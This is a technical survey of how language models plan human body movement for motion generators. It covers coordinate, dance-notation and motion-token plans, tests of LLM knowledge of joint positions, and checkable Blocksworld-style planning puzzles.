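A plan in ordinary words usually leaves out exact distances, timing and points of contact. PRO-Motion's vocabulary can describe the hands as "spread apart" but can't specify a distance such as 40 centimetres. "Waves" doesn't specify how long the wave lasts, and "sits on the couch" doesn't specify where the body touches the seat. The generator fills these gaps with what was typical in its training data.

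A planner could write "walks 3.2 metres in four seconds", but the generator can follow this only if it has learned what those numbers mean. *LaMoGen* (Jiang, Au and colleagues, 2026) notes that HumanML3D's captions usually don't specify step counts or timing. Generators asked for five steps forward and three back often produce a generic series of forward steps. To avoid this problem, the systems below replace some or all of the text plan with joint coordinates, symbols from dance notation or motion tokens.

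### Coordinates in a room

*TSTMotion* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to plan where parts of the body should be in a 3D scene. The scene is a point cloud, a large set of points on surfaces, which a language model can't easily read. So the system renders it from 16 angles, and other models identify the objects and work out the space each one occupies. GPT-4 picks out the object the request refers to. It then receives a floor map of the obstacles and the target, plus a map of the target's height at each point, which might distinguish a couch's seat from its back.

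GPT-4 first answers simpler questions, such as which part of the target the body will touch. It then writes a plan $s$ that gives spatial positions for the relevant joints. A mask $M$ marks the joints and frames the plan covers, and the generator fills in the rest.

The generator is a diffusion model trained without scenes, and it needs no further training. At each denoising step it estimates the clean motion $\hat{x}_0$ as usual. Forward kinematics (FK), a standard calculation, converts the estimated joint rotations into positions, and the system measures how far these are from the plan:

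$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s[M] - \mathrm{FK}(\hat{x}_0)[M]\rVert^2$$

It then adjusts the estimate in the direction that reduces the mismatch, where $x_k$ is the noisy motion at step $k$ and $\lambda = 2$ sets the strength:

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 - \lambda\,\nabla_{x_k} L_{\text{align}}$$

A similar adjustment pushes the body out of any furniture it overlaps. The generator doesn't have to interpret the plan, so it doesn't matter that its training captions contained no coordinates. Finally, another language-model call checks the motion and can send the system back to the planning stage once.

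The main test used HUMANISE, a dataset that covers only walking, sitting, lying and standing. In the table, distance is the shortest gap between the body and the target object.

| Version | Distance to target (m) | Contact score |
|---|---|---|
| TSTMotion | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Plan fed in as an ordinary input | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| No adjustment for overlap | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Object boxes instead of maps | 0.72 | 0.90 |
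| No final check | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| DIMOS, with TSTMotion's object finder | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Model published with HUMANISE | 1.01 | 0.73 |

Feeding the planned joint positions to the generator as an ordinary input loses most of the plan's benefit. Finding the right object may matter as much as how the plan is fed in. DIMOS, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, can't locate objects itself, but it does almost as well as TSTMotion when given TSTMotion's object finder. None of the versions replaces GPT-4's planned positions with those of a simpler planner, so the table doesn't isolate the value of GPT-4's planning.

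An average gap of 71 centimetres is also large for tasks such as sitting on a couch, where the gap should be about zero. Perhaps a minority of motions went to the wrong object and raised the average. The contact score wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it measures how close the body is to any part of the scene, including the wrong object.

On a separate set of 80 descriptions in 16 scenes, TSTMotion also beat AffordMotion, a model trained on motion in scenes. Its R-precision was 0.592, compared with 0.478 for AffordMotion. Human ratings of quality were closer, at 2.55 and 2.39, with standard deviations above 1.

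### Searching for better coordinates

*Re2MoGen* (Zheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses coordinates to plan unfamiliar movements. Its planner, DeepSeek-R1, writes how far the pelvis, wrists and ankles move between keyframes half a second apart. The prompt gives the body's measurements, such as a pelvis height of 0.9052 metres, and two worked examples. It describes directions as "forward-backward" or "up-down" instead of x, y and z.

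A single attempt at such a plan is often poor, so the system runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of partial plans and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each node adds two keyframes. In each of 30 rounds, the search picks a partial plan and has the language model complete it. The system turns the completed plan into full-body poses, renders them as images and scores them with CLIP. It stores the first two new keyframes as a node and passes the score back to every node on the path. To pick a branch, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child $v'$ of the current node $v$ with the highest value of

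$$Q(v') + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v)}{N(v')}}$$

$Q$ is a node's average score and $N$ is its number of visits. The square-root term is larger for rarely visited branches, so the search occasionally returns to them.

The CLIP score doesn't measure whether the keyframes are in the right order, because it averages the similarity between the description and each rendered keyframe. A plan for "bend down and jump up" would get the same score if its keyframes were reversed. The search can find better poses, but getting them in the right order still depends on the language model.

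The positions of five joints don't determine a whole-body pose, so Zheng and colleagues use a pose model trained on real human poses to search for a natural pose that puts those joints in the planned positions. They then fine-tune a motion diffusion model called MLD to pass through the key poses, allowing it to reach each one somewhat earlier or later than planned. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward motions in which the feet don't slide, float or sink into the floor.

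The main test of Re2MoGen used 40 descriptions from HumanML3D, after the team removed similar descriptions from the training data. A vision-language model rated each motion from 0 to 5 for its match with the text and its naturalness. Re2MoGen averaged 2.72, compared with 1.44 for MLD without a planner. Re2MoGen also had the best CLIP score, but that is weak evidence because its search maximised nearly the same quantity.

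Without the tree search, the rating fell to 1.96. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 lowered it more, to 1.83 with Qwen-Plus, 1.77 with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.54 with InternLM. These versions apparently kept the search, so DeepSeek-R1 with one attempt beat weaker models with many. Unlike GPT-3.5 in PRO-Motion, the planner here has a measurable effect. However, the rating prompt defines 2 to 3 as a partial match, and on 100 descriptions from another dataset the lead over the best baseline was smaller, at 2.17 to 1.75.

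The planned motions also needed reinforcement learning to correct physical errors. It reduced the average distance they floated above the floor from 17 millimetres to 2.5, compared with 2 for plain MLD, and reduced penetration of the floor from 33 to 22. The corrected motions were easier for a simulated humanoid to track, and the team ran several on a real robot.

### Symbols from dance notation

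Choreographers have long been able to write down movement precisely in Labanotation. Each column on the staff stands for a part of the body. A symbol's shape and shading show direction and height, and its length shows duration. Jiang and colleagues adapted the system so that each main symbol corresponds to one sentence in a fixed format, such as "Support Right steps to right in 2 seconds".

LaMoGen's planner writes these sentences in a compact code. For example, (right, 2, 0.25) means the right foot steps forward in a quarter of a second. The code allows 54 movements for the feet and 81 for each hand. Before planning, the system uses CLIP to find the three training captions closest to the request and shows the language model their symbol plans. After planning, a transformer adds details such as the bend of a limb, and a decoder produces the motion. When Jiang and colleagues requested a five-second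 forward walk, the planner wrote ten half-second steps, and the motion lasted 5.2 seconds.

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests order and timing directly. It converts the real and the generated motion into symbols and finds their *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of symbols that appears in the same order in both. For one part of the body, with real sequence $S$ and generated sequence $\hat{S}$, the order score is

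$$\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(S,\hat{S})}{\max(|S|,|\hat{S}|)}$$

If the right sequence is "forward, rest, back" and the generator produces "back, rest, forward", the longest match is one symbol long, so the score is 1/3. The timing score applies the same formula after repeating each symbol for every frame it lasts, so it also reflects duration. These scores can detect reversed steps that R-precision would probably miss.

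The results below are averages over both feet and both hands. The last row uses symbols taken from the recorded motion, which shows how well the rest of the system performs with a nearly perfect plan.

| Source of the symbol plan | Order | Timing | FID | Top-3 R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.467 | 0.355 | 5.56 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1, no retrieved examples | 0.496 | 0.467 | 3.41 | 0.200 |
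| GPT-4.1, three examples | 0.533 | 0.501 | 1.86 | 0.208 |
| Recorded motion | 0.626 | 0.628 | 1.77 | 0.211 |

On order, GPT-4.1's plans close about two-fifths of the gap between using no plan and using the recorded plan. On timing, they close slightly more than half. R-precision barely improves. Even real recordings score only 0.216 on it here, because most of the benchmark is walking, running and jumping, and the descriptions are similar.

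The planner can copy a stored plan if the retrieval database already contains "walks in a circle", but copying can't explain the whole gain in timing, because most of it remains without any examples. A weak planner can also make some results worse. On the full HumanML3D test set, plans from GPT-4.1 mini improved the timing of the feet but made the order of their movements slightly worse than with no plan (0.437 against 0.467).

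The benchmark favours LaMoGen over other systems because it scores motion in the notation that LaMoGen learned to reproduce. A fairer test is to add the symbols to an existing generator. When Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4.1's symbols to MDM, MDM's order score rose from 0.338 to 0.475 and its timing score from 0.298 to 0.438. FID fell from 22.8 to 1.9, about a twelvefold reduction, although they describe it in the text as twentyfold.

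Symbols lose information too. LaMoGen has only three levels of height, and it can represent brisk and gentle raises of the hand with the same symbols. Jiang and colleagues blame this loss for LaMoGen's FID of 0.252 on HumanML3D, compared with 0.103 for the best baseline. Using seven levels lowered the FID to 0.184 but doubled the length of the prompts and replies, and required symbols that a trained notator wouldn't recognise.

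### Language models that write motion tokens

*In-Context Model Predictive Generation* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, as both the planner and the generator. The first call rewrites the request as a list of simple actions, using only verbs from a fixed set. The second call turns that list into motion tokens, each covering eight frames. The model has no training on these tokens, so it has to infer what they mean from examples in the prompt.

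The second call proposes ten possible continuations. A tracking controller tries to perform the next four tokens of each in a physics simulator, and the system computes

$$R_{\text{phy}}(m)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma^{\,j-1}R(o+m_{1:j})}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma^{\,j-1}}$$

Here $o$ is the motion so far, $m_{1:j}$ is the first $j$ tokens of the continuation, and $R$ is the controller's reward, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, earlier tokens count slightly more. The system keeps the most feasible continuations, adds a score for how well rendered frames match the text, and appends the best one to the motion. It then generates ten more. Control engineers call this general approach model predictive control.

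The simulator's feedback affects the choice of tokens but never changes the list of actions. The matching score also compares the motion with the planner's list rather than with the original request. If the planner misreads "bow" as drawing a bow and arrow, a motion that accurately shows archery will score well.

The team tested the planner by removing the first call on 500 complex requests:

- **LLaMA-3.1-70B:** success fell from 74.9% to 53.6%, and FID rose from 0.614 to 0.932.
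- **Gemini 3 Pro:** success fell from 86.3% to 84.7%, and FID rose from 0.514 to 0.536.

For Gemini, the difference in success is only eight requests, which could easily be chance. The second call also prompts the model to reason step by step, so a strong model can presumably plan there. "Success" seems to mean that the simulated body could perform the motion, and FID ignores the text, so neither measures whether the planner brought the motion closer to the request. Still, the experiment suggests that a separate planning call is becoming less necessary as language models improve.

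The system takes about ten seconds per motion, compared with a quarter of a second for T2M-GPT. Its success rate was 77.2% on BABEL, a dataset that includes many actions not found in HumanML3D. AnySkill, which trains a new controller for each request, reached 84.1%.

*PlanMoGPT* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model to write a plan in motion tokens as well. The plan is meant to fix a problem with short tokens. Neighbouring tokens are so alike that the model can predict the next one well from the last few, so it learns to neglect the text. Given a long description, T2M-GPT might keep jumping and leave out the other actions.

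PlanMoGPT first writes every fourth token of the motion, then every second token, and then the full sequence. Each token covers two frames, so for a six-second motion at 20 frames per second, the model writes a plan of about 15 tokens, a more detailed plan of about 30, and then all 60. Neighbouring tokens in the sparse plan are further apart in time, so the model has to rely more on the description. The later stages can still draw on the earlier ones.

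Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, with 1 billion parameters, and compared different plans while keeping the model and the tokens the same:

| Plan before the full sequence | Top-1 R-precision | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.130 |
| Every 8th token | 0.506 | 0.162 |
| Every 4th token | 0.514 | 0.128 |
| Every 2nd token | 0.508 | 0.104 |
| Every 4th, then every 2nd | 0.521 | 0.106 |
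| Every 8th, 4th, then 2nd | 0.519 | 0.119 |

This is the clearest evidence in this group that planning itself helps. The planner receives the same description in every row, so better paraphrasing can't explain the improvement. The extra computation from writing more tokens also seems an unlikely explanation, because the longest plan did no better than the one in the row above. The gain in R-precision is modest, and the best scores exceed the score for real recordings.

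The benefit of planning was clearer for longer motions, as expected if the plan keeps the model from losing track. On sequences averaging 20 seconds, planning reduced FID from 0.335 to 0.189 and raised R-precision from 0.362 to 0.394. The team made these sequences by joining shorter recordings and using GPT-4 to merge their captions. They judged 86% of a sample of 100 to be reliable.

### The case against language

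Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think Before You Move* that motion should be planned in a learned space of movement rather than in words. "Walk dejectedly" conveys an intention but leaves out changes in speed, shifts of weight and the timing of each footfall. A chain-of-thought in text would leave them out too, because English descriptions of details such as how someone's weight moves during a dance step are long-winded and imprecise.

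Latent Motion Reasoning trains two sets of codes. The coarse codes compress a motion heavily and are trained to reflect the meaning of its description. The fine codes are trained only to reproduce the motion accurately. The generator writes the coarse codes first and uses them as a plan for the fine ones. PlanMoGPT is similar, but its plan is a sample of ordinary motion tokens rather than codes with their own training objective.

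Qian and colleagues added this planning stage to two existing generators. For T2M-GPT, it cut FID by 71% on HumanML3D and by 64% on the smaller KIT-ML dataset. For MotionStreamer, which uses continuous vectors instead of a codebook, it cut FID by 15% on HumanML3D.

These are good results for planning in a motion space, but they only compare each generator with and without a planning stage, so they don't show that planning in words is worse. MotionStreamer gained much less than T2M-GPT, which suggests that some of T2M-GPT's gain came from making up for that generator's weaknesses.

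The argument that text plans lose information is weaker than it looks, because the request is itself in words. "Walk dejectedly" doesn't specify footfall timings, so a text plan can't lose them. Some part of the system has to supply them, and a generator trained on recorded movement is a sensible choice. A plan in motion codes may still help by settling those details early and keeping them consistent. The argument is stronger when the planner has information that the generator lacks, such as the distance to a couch, which a text plan like "walks to the couch" omits.

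Language and the alternatives overlap. DeepSeek-R1 writes Re2MoGen's coordinates as text, and every main symbol in LaMoGen has an equivalent English sentence. English can also express exact timing, such as "in 0.25 seconds", but most generators haven't learned to follow such an instruction. Better captions could partly fix this.

Plans in text also have practical advantages. A person can read one, notice that it specifies the wrong hand and correct it before anything moves. A developer can replace the language model without retraining the generator, as Fu and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can't do this with PlanMoGPT, because its planner and generator are the same network. Training its 1-billion-parameter language model on HumanML3D took only about 29 hours on one GPU, but the strongest language models are far larger, and outsiders generally can't train them on a new set of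 tokens.

A plan written as text can still be hard to check. In one of the worked examples in Re2MoGen's prompt, the explanation says that the pelvis moves right and upward, but the numbers it refers to mean left and downward. If such a mistake can remain in an example written for the prompt, a user is unlikely to notice one in a page of coordinates.

Some systems use both media. IRG-MotionLLM alternates between generating a motion and writing an assessment of it, which it can use to improve the next version. The motion keeps its detail, and a person can read what the model identified as wrong. The assessment is useful only if it is accurate and the revision actually follows it. (Some robot systems also plan in coarse action tokens.)

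### Comparing the forms

| System | What the planner outputs | Training needed | What a person can inspect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSTMotion | Joint positions in a scene | None beyond existing models | Positions, easiest to check when drawn in the scene | Distance to target 0.71 m, against 1.01 m for a trained model |
| Re2MoGen | Movements of five joints | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for new descriptions | Numbers and rendered key poses | Rating of 2.72 out of 5, against 1.44 without a planner |
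| LaMoGen | Timed symbols | Detail model and decoder, but not the planner | Every main movement and its duration | Timing score 0.501, against 0.355 without a plan |
| In-Context Model Predictive Generation | A list of actions, then motion tokens | Token encoder and retrieval model, but not the planner | The list of actions; tokens only after decoding | Planner adds 21 points to success with LLaMA, 2 with Gemini |
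| PlanMoGPT | Sparse motion tokens | Language model and token encoder | Little without decoding | FID on long motions 0.189, against 0.335 without a plan |
| Latent Motion Reasoning | Learned coarse codes | Both sets of codes and the generator | Little without decoding | FID 15% to 71% lower than without planning |

None of the results above compares two forms of plan with everything else held equal. The systems also differ in their language models, generators and tests, so the last column can't be used to rank the forms. The closest comparison is between MDM with and without LaMoGen's symbols, but the same information in words might have helped just as much.

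LaMoGen's fixed sentences would make that experiment fairly easy. Researchers could train one generator on the symbols and an otherwise identical one on the matching sentences, then have the same language model plan for both. They could add coordinates and motion tokens to the test by extracting all four forms from the same recordings.

Each form would need two scores, one with plans taken from recordings and one with plans from the language model. The score with recorded plans would measure how much useful information the form carries, and the drop from that score to the other would measure how well the language model can write in that form. Coordinates might have the highest score with recorded plans but also the largest drop, because they can specify a movement precisely but a language model may get the numbers wrong.

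## Direct tests of what language models know about body movement

A motion generator can make up for a vague or slightly wrong plan, so a good result may be due mostly to the generator rather than the language model that wrote the plan. To find out what the model itself knows, researchers can replace the generator with a simple program that does only what the plan specifies.

Planning a movement requires knowing both its *steps* and the body *positions* involved. In a throw, the steps are to bring the arm back, shift the weight and swing the arm forward. The positions include how far the upper arm rotates and how much the elbow bends. Ordinary text often describes steps but seldom gives positions, because readers have bodies and don't need them spelled out.

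In an early test, *From Text to Motion* (Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Alter3, a humanoid robot with 43 air-driven axes. GPT-4 first described a movement in about ten lines, then wrote code that set the axes to numerical values. For example, 255 turned the pupils left and 0 turned them right. In an online study, 107 people rated nine motions from 1 to 5. Taking a selfie scored 3.0 and pretending to be a ghost scored 3.1. The motions scored significantly higher than the control videos, but the controls paired random movements with random labels, so they were easy to beat. GPT-4 also received no feedback about the resulting movement, such as how high the robot had raised its hand. Because each motion received only one overall score, the results don't show whether a low score came from the description or the axis values.

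### Separating steps from positions

Li, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?*, measured the two kinds of knowledge separately. They wrote 20 instructions that cover the basic types of movement and use all parts of the body, with each arm involved in 16 and each leg in 13. Five language models then went through the same stages:

- **High-level plan:** the model divides the instruction into steps and describes the body's movement in each.
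- **Low-level plan:** for each step, the model picks a position for every body part from a fixed list. The options for an elbow include "neutral" and "bent in 90 degrees".
- **Animation:** fixed rules convert each position into joint rotations, and the program moves every joint at a constant rate from one pose to the next.

The last stage contains no learned model of movement. If the language model picks the wrong position for an arm, the arm goes there.

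Three people rated each high-level plan from 1 to 5 for whether a body could carry it out and whether it included the key movements. For the low-level test, all the models worked from the same plans, which GPT-4o had written and the team had corrected by hand, so that a model's poor planning didn't also lower its low-level score. Li and colleagues compared the positions each model chose with their own annotations. Finally, five people rated each complete animation made from a model's own plan and positions, as well as animations made from the annotated positions.

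| Model | Plan, one request | Plan, piece by piece | Correct positions, all options at once | Correct positions, narrowed down | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.42 | 4.57 | 70.8% | 73.5% | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 4.68 | 67.5% | 70.9% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.93 | 4.67 | 65.3% | 68.1% | 2.87 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.33 | 3.50 | 21.7% | 67.2% | 2.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | not scored | 4.07 | 45.9% | 52.6% | 2.13 |
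| Hand-annotated positions | | | | | 4.57 |

The best plans score close to the top of the scale, while the best animations score near the middle. The simple animation program isn't the main reason for this gap, because its animations scored 4.57 when people chose the positions. The program's stiff movement might lower scores by about 0.4 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices lowered its score by another 1.3.

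Most of that loss seems to come from the positions, because the models are better at listing the steps of a movement than at specifying the joint angles. GPT-4o-mini wrote plans as good as GPT-4o's, but it chose fewer correct positions and its animations scored lower. Claude's plans were rated slightly below both, but its positions and animations were the best. A benchmark score for a complete system couldn't show this, because R-precision would fall whether the planner forgot a step or put an arm in the wrong place, and a good generator might hide either error.

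The pattern is less clear for the two weakest models. Llama chose far fewer correct positions than GPT-3.5-turbo, but raters gave both models' animations the same score. Li and colleagues suspect that raters give similarly low scores to anything below a certain quality. Llama's better plans may also have made up for its worse positions.

Highly rated plans can still ask for something a body can't do or leave out a movement that the action needs. If the task is to pick up an object with one foot, for example, a plan that lifts both feet at once is impossible, and one that never shifts the weight onto the other leg is incomplete. The animated figure has no weight, so it would carry out both plans without falling over. Rating the plan as text can catch errors that don't show in the animation.

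### Asking in smaller pieces

In the piece-by-piece version, the model answers separate questions for each step about the body's movements, its state, the timing and whether the action is complete, instead of writing the whole plan at once. This raised GPT-4o-mini's rating by 0.74, almost to GPT-4o's level, so the smaller model could apparently generate the steps but didn't include them all in a single answer. The other three models gained only 0.13 to 0.17, which could easily be chance with 20 instructions.

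Dividing up the choice of positions also helped. All five models did worst when given every option at once. GPT-3.5-turbo got only 21.7% right that way, perhaps because it couldn't handle the long prompt. It got 67.2% right when it first chose whether a joint was straight or bent and then, if it was bent, by how much.

For the upper arms and upper legs, the models did better when they evaluated the possible positions one at a time than when they narrowed down the options. An elbow mostly bends and straightens, so it makes sense to start by deciding whether it is straight or bent. An upper arm can move forwards, sideways and upwards, and can also twist, so starting with just one of these directions may force a choice before the model has taken the others into account.

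This freedom of movement is also Li and colleagues' tentative explanation for why the upper arm had notably low accuracy. Shoulder errors are costly as well. If a straight arm is 70 centimetres long, rotating the shoulder 30 degrees too far moves the fingertips by about 36 centimetres. The same error at the wrist moves them by about 9. Raters judged Claude's head and torso movements good about three-quarters of the time, but its arm movements only 25% to 29% of the time. (These figures leave out ratings in which the body part was irrelevant to the action.)

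The accuracy figures can overstate what a model knows. Someone waving barely moves their legs, so a program that always answered "neutral" would get some positions right without knowing anything. The figures can also understate it, because people wave with their elbows bent by different amounts, and a reasonable choice that differs from the annotation counts as wrong. Whole poses are also less likely to be right than single positions. If a gesture depends on four positions, each with a 73.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all four are right only about 29% of the time.

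The models could handle approximate spatial descriptions, such as how far to bend when wiping a table one metre high. They failed at requests that needed precision, such as picking up an object with a foot, and were poor at giving accurate numbers for the avatar's movement. *Re2MoGen* limits its planner to five joints partly for this reason. Small errors do more damage when planning for a whole body, because its joints depend strongly on one another. The models had less trouble with unfamiliar ideas. They could plan how to strut like a peacock and could tell an ordinary kneeling bow from a Japanese one.

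### How far to trust the ratings

A test with twenty instructions is large enough to show a gap of 1.3 points between the best model and the hand-annotated animations, but too small to rank models that score 4.57 and 4.68. All nine raters had backgrounds in AI research, and animators or physiotherapists might notice different faults.

The raters agreed more about the plans than about the animations, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 for the plans and 0.53 for the animations (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the many valid ways of performing a movement. Comparing two animations side by side may be easier than scoring one. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people compared pairs of human movements that language models had drawn as moving dots, and two experts agreed on about 95% of the pairs. That percentage isn't comparable with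 kappa because it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the animations from frames one second apart. It gave Claude's animations 3.65 and the hand-annotated ones 3.97, a gap of 0.32 points, compared with 1.28 in the human ratings. A team relying on Gemini alone might have concluded that Claude had nearly solved the problem. Other experiments that use a vision-language model as the judge, including Re2MoGen's main test, may have a similar weakness.

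### From poses to movement

Li and colleagues' animation program creates the movement between poses, so the language model doesn't have to. *Social Structure Matters in 3D Human-Human Interaction Generation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test without this help. Qwen3.5 had to control a simulated body directly by writing the motion itself in a structured, token-like form. The requests were as simple as stepping forward, bowing or waving.

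Qwen3.5 sometimes got the pose roughly right and lifted the correct arm, but the body often stayed close to a single pose. When the prompt asked for a step forward, the body frequently stayed in place. The joints moved less, and in fewer frames, than in motion generated by a dedicated motion model. This may be partly because neighbouring frames are so alike, a problem that PlanMoGPT addresses with sparse plans. The method is also slow for long motions, because each new piece adds to the text the model has to process. These results cover one model and one way of writing motion, so other formats might work better.

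The same model was much better at working out the steps of an interaction between two people. Wang and colleagues therefore used it for planning and generated the movement with HY-Motion 1.0, which they adapted to handle two people instead of one. The planner divides a request into one to four phases, labels each as approach, contact, release or in-place, and writes a sentence for each person. For example, if the request is for one person to take a paper from a pocket and pass it to another, the first person reaches for the paper in phase one while the other waits, and the handover takes place in phase two.

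The executor generates both people's motion phase by phase, starting each phase from the last frames of the previous one so that the motion continues smoothly. Each person's generator also receives the partner's latest motion, expressed relative to that person's own body, because a sentence like "receives the paper" doesn't specify where the partner's hand is.

Twelve people with research backgrounds in computer vision or related areas rated the planner's phases 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy. The published examples still contain errors. One request calls for the first person to advance and attack with the right hand while the other retreats. The plan has the first person advance with a raised hand, "preparing to strike", but ends before the attack.

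| System | Top-1 R-precision | Average rank from people (1 best, 7 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and adapted HY-Motion | 24.7% | 2.79 |
| Planner and original HY-Motion | 20.3% | 3.81 |
| InterMask, no planner | 17.2% | 3.17 |
| InterGen, no planner | 17.3% | 3.53 |
| Adapted HY-Motion, no planner | 15.3% | not ranked |

Real recordings scored 26.9% on R-precision. The planner helps the adapted generator, although some of the benefit may come from splitting a sentence about two people into one sentence per person. When the planner was used with the original HY-Motion, the system beat InterMask and InterGen on R-precision, but people ranked it below both. The plan specified each person's actions, but neither generator had any information about where the other person was.

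### What newer models add

All five models in Li and colleagues' test date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. Wang and colleagues did give ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 one request, in which someone pats a seated person's shoulders from behind. All four wrote sensible plans, except that Gemini 3 left out the final release. A single unscored example can't show that models have improved, but it fits the earlier finding that models can list the right steps.

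*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart, tests a level of detail between steps and joint positions. It gave nine vision-language models the task of finding an object in a simulated house and sitting on it. Every half second, the model receives the view from the body's camera and chooses one of eight skills, such as walking, turning or sitting, along with numbers for distance, angle or height. A motion generator performs the skill, and the simulator applies gravity and collisions but never lets the body lose its balance.

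The best model succeeded in only 16.8% of 1,218 episodes. The models usually had no trouble seeing the target, but they couldn't reliably tell whether they had arrived, where the body was in relation to the furniture, or whether it had bumped into something. Most individual decisions could still have been right. If an episode took 100 decisions and any error ruined it, a model that was right 98% of the time would succeed in about 13% of episodes. The generator handled every joint angle, so better knowledge of body positions alone wouldn't have fixed these failures.

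Models show a similar weakness when they interpret movement in video. On *SOMA* (2026), which uses video from a camera worn on the body, the best model trailed people by 45 points at counting repetitions and by 25 on questions about coordinating both hands. Models were better at recognising cues in single frames than at following movement over time. Guo, He and colleagues (2026) found in *MotionHalluc* that models comparing two exercise videos often got the direction, body part or timing of a difference wrong. Supplying measurements such as joint angles improved performance by 10.6% on average. Interpreting a movement is a different task from planning one, but a planner meant to correct its own positions has to do both.

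Repeating the position test would be fairly easy, because it compares the model's choices with existing annotations and needs no human raters. If a 2026 model chose nearly all the positions correctly, timing would be the next thing to test, since the constant-rate animation barely tests it.

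## Planning puzzles with checkable answers

Planning puzzles test whether a language model can put steps in a workable order and keep track of what each step changes. A short program can decide whether a plan works, which avoids a problem with tests of joint positions, where a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. The puzzles involve no joints, balance or timing, so the score reflects only the planner.

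### A small planning problem

A *classical planning problem* consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) defines a state by which facts about the world are true and which are false. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it is possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. If $s$ is the set of true facts, action $a$ is possible only when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the new state is

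$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{del}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ makes false, and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ is the set of facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible at the point where it occurs and the goal is true at the end.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which one hand rearranges lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions:

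- **Pick up** a block from the table. Nothing may be on top of it, and the hand must be empty.
- **Put down** the block in the hand.
- **Stack** the block in the hand on another one, which must have nothing on top of it.
- **Unstack** a block from another one. Nothing may be on top of it, and the hand must be empty.

Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A plausible plan uncovers A, puts it on B and then moves B onto C:

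| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A is on B, which is half of the goal |
| 5 | Pick up B | Impossible, because A is on top of B |

The plan achieves half of the goal too early. A valid six-action plan keeps the first two steps, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

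Everyday language can also hide a missing step. "Take C off A, then pick up A" sounds fine, but the hand is still holding C. Researchers can miss such steps too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) describe an example where blocks a and b are on the table and the goal is to put a on b. They count a single action, stacking a on b, although their rules appear to require picking up a first.

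A checker would catch both errors. Researchers write the problem in a formal language called PDDL, and a program such as VAL runs the plan one action at a time, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches the goal. It accepts any plan that works, including one nobody expected. Unlike R-precision, it reliably catches steps in an order that can't work. Researchers can also generate new problems of any size, so the answers are less likely to have been in a model's training data. The checker shows with certainty that a plan failed, but the failure can still have several causes, such as misreading the problem or losing track of a block.

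### Early results

Valmeekam (2022), in *PlanBench*, objected that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something it has read. A model asked how to make tea, for example, could repeat a familiar list. PlanBench instead used formal problems like those in planning competitions, and even the best models of the time fell well short on many of its tests. Its Blocksworld problems were small, with at most five blocks, and none needed more than 16 actions.

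A stricter test, "Mystery Blocksworld", gives the actions and facts meaningless names, so "on" might become "pred7" and "stack" might become "act3". The preconditions, effects and valid plans stay the same, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. If a language model's score falls, the model must have been getting help from the ordinary meaning of the words. Some early models couldn't solve any of the renamed problems.

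Chain-of-thought prompting was an obvious remedy. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested it on Blocksworld and simpler reasoning tasks in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) and concluded that worked examples helped only when the model could match the new problem to an example in a straightforward way. This finding applies to prompting with examples of reasoning. Models since trained specifically to reason at length do much better, so it doesn't show a limit on written reasoning in general.

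In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan reliably or check their own plans, but are a good source of candidate plans and approximate knowledge. They propose that an outside checker with an exact model of the problem test each candidate. If a plan fails, the system can feed the reason back to the language model and request another plan.

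A checker can help a lot even when the model is weak. If 30% of a model's plans are valid and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in five attempts is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$, but without a checker, nobody would know which plan to use. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10% to 12% of the puzzles alone and about 43% in a framework with a checker, though the smaller o1-mini solved only about 10% even in that framework.

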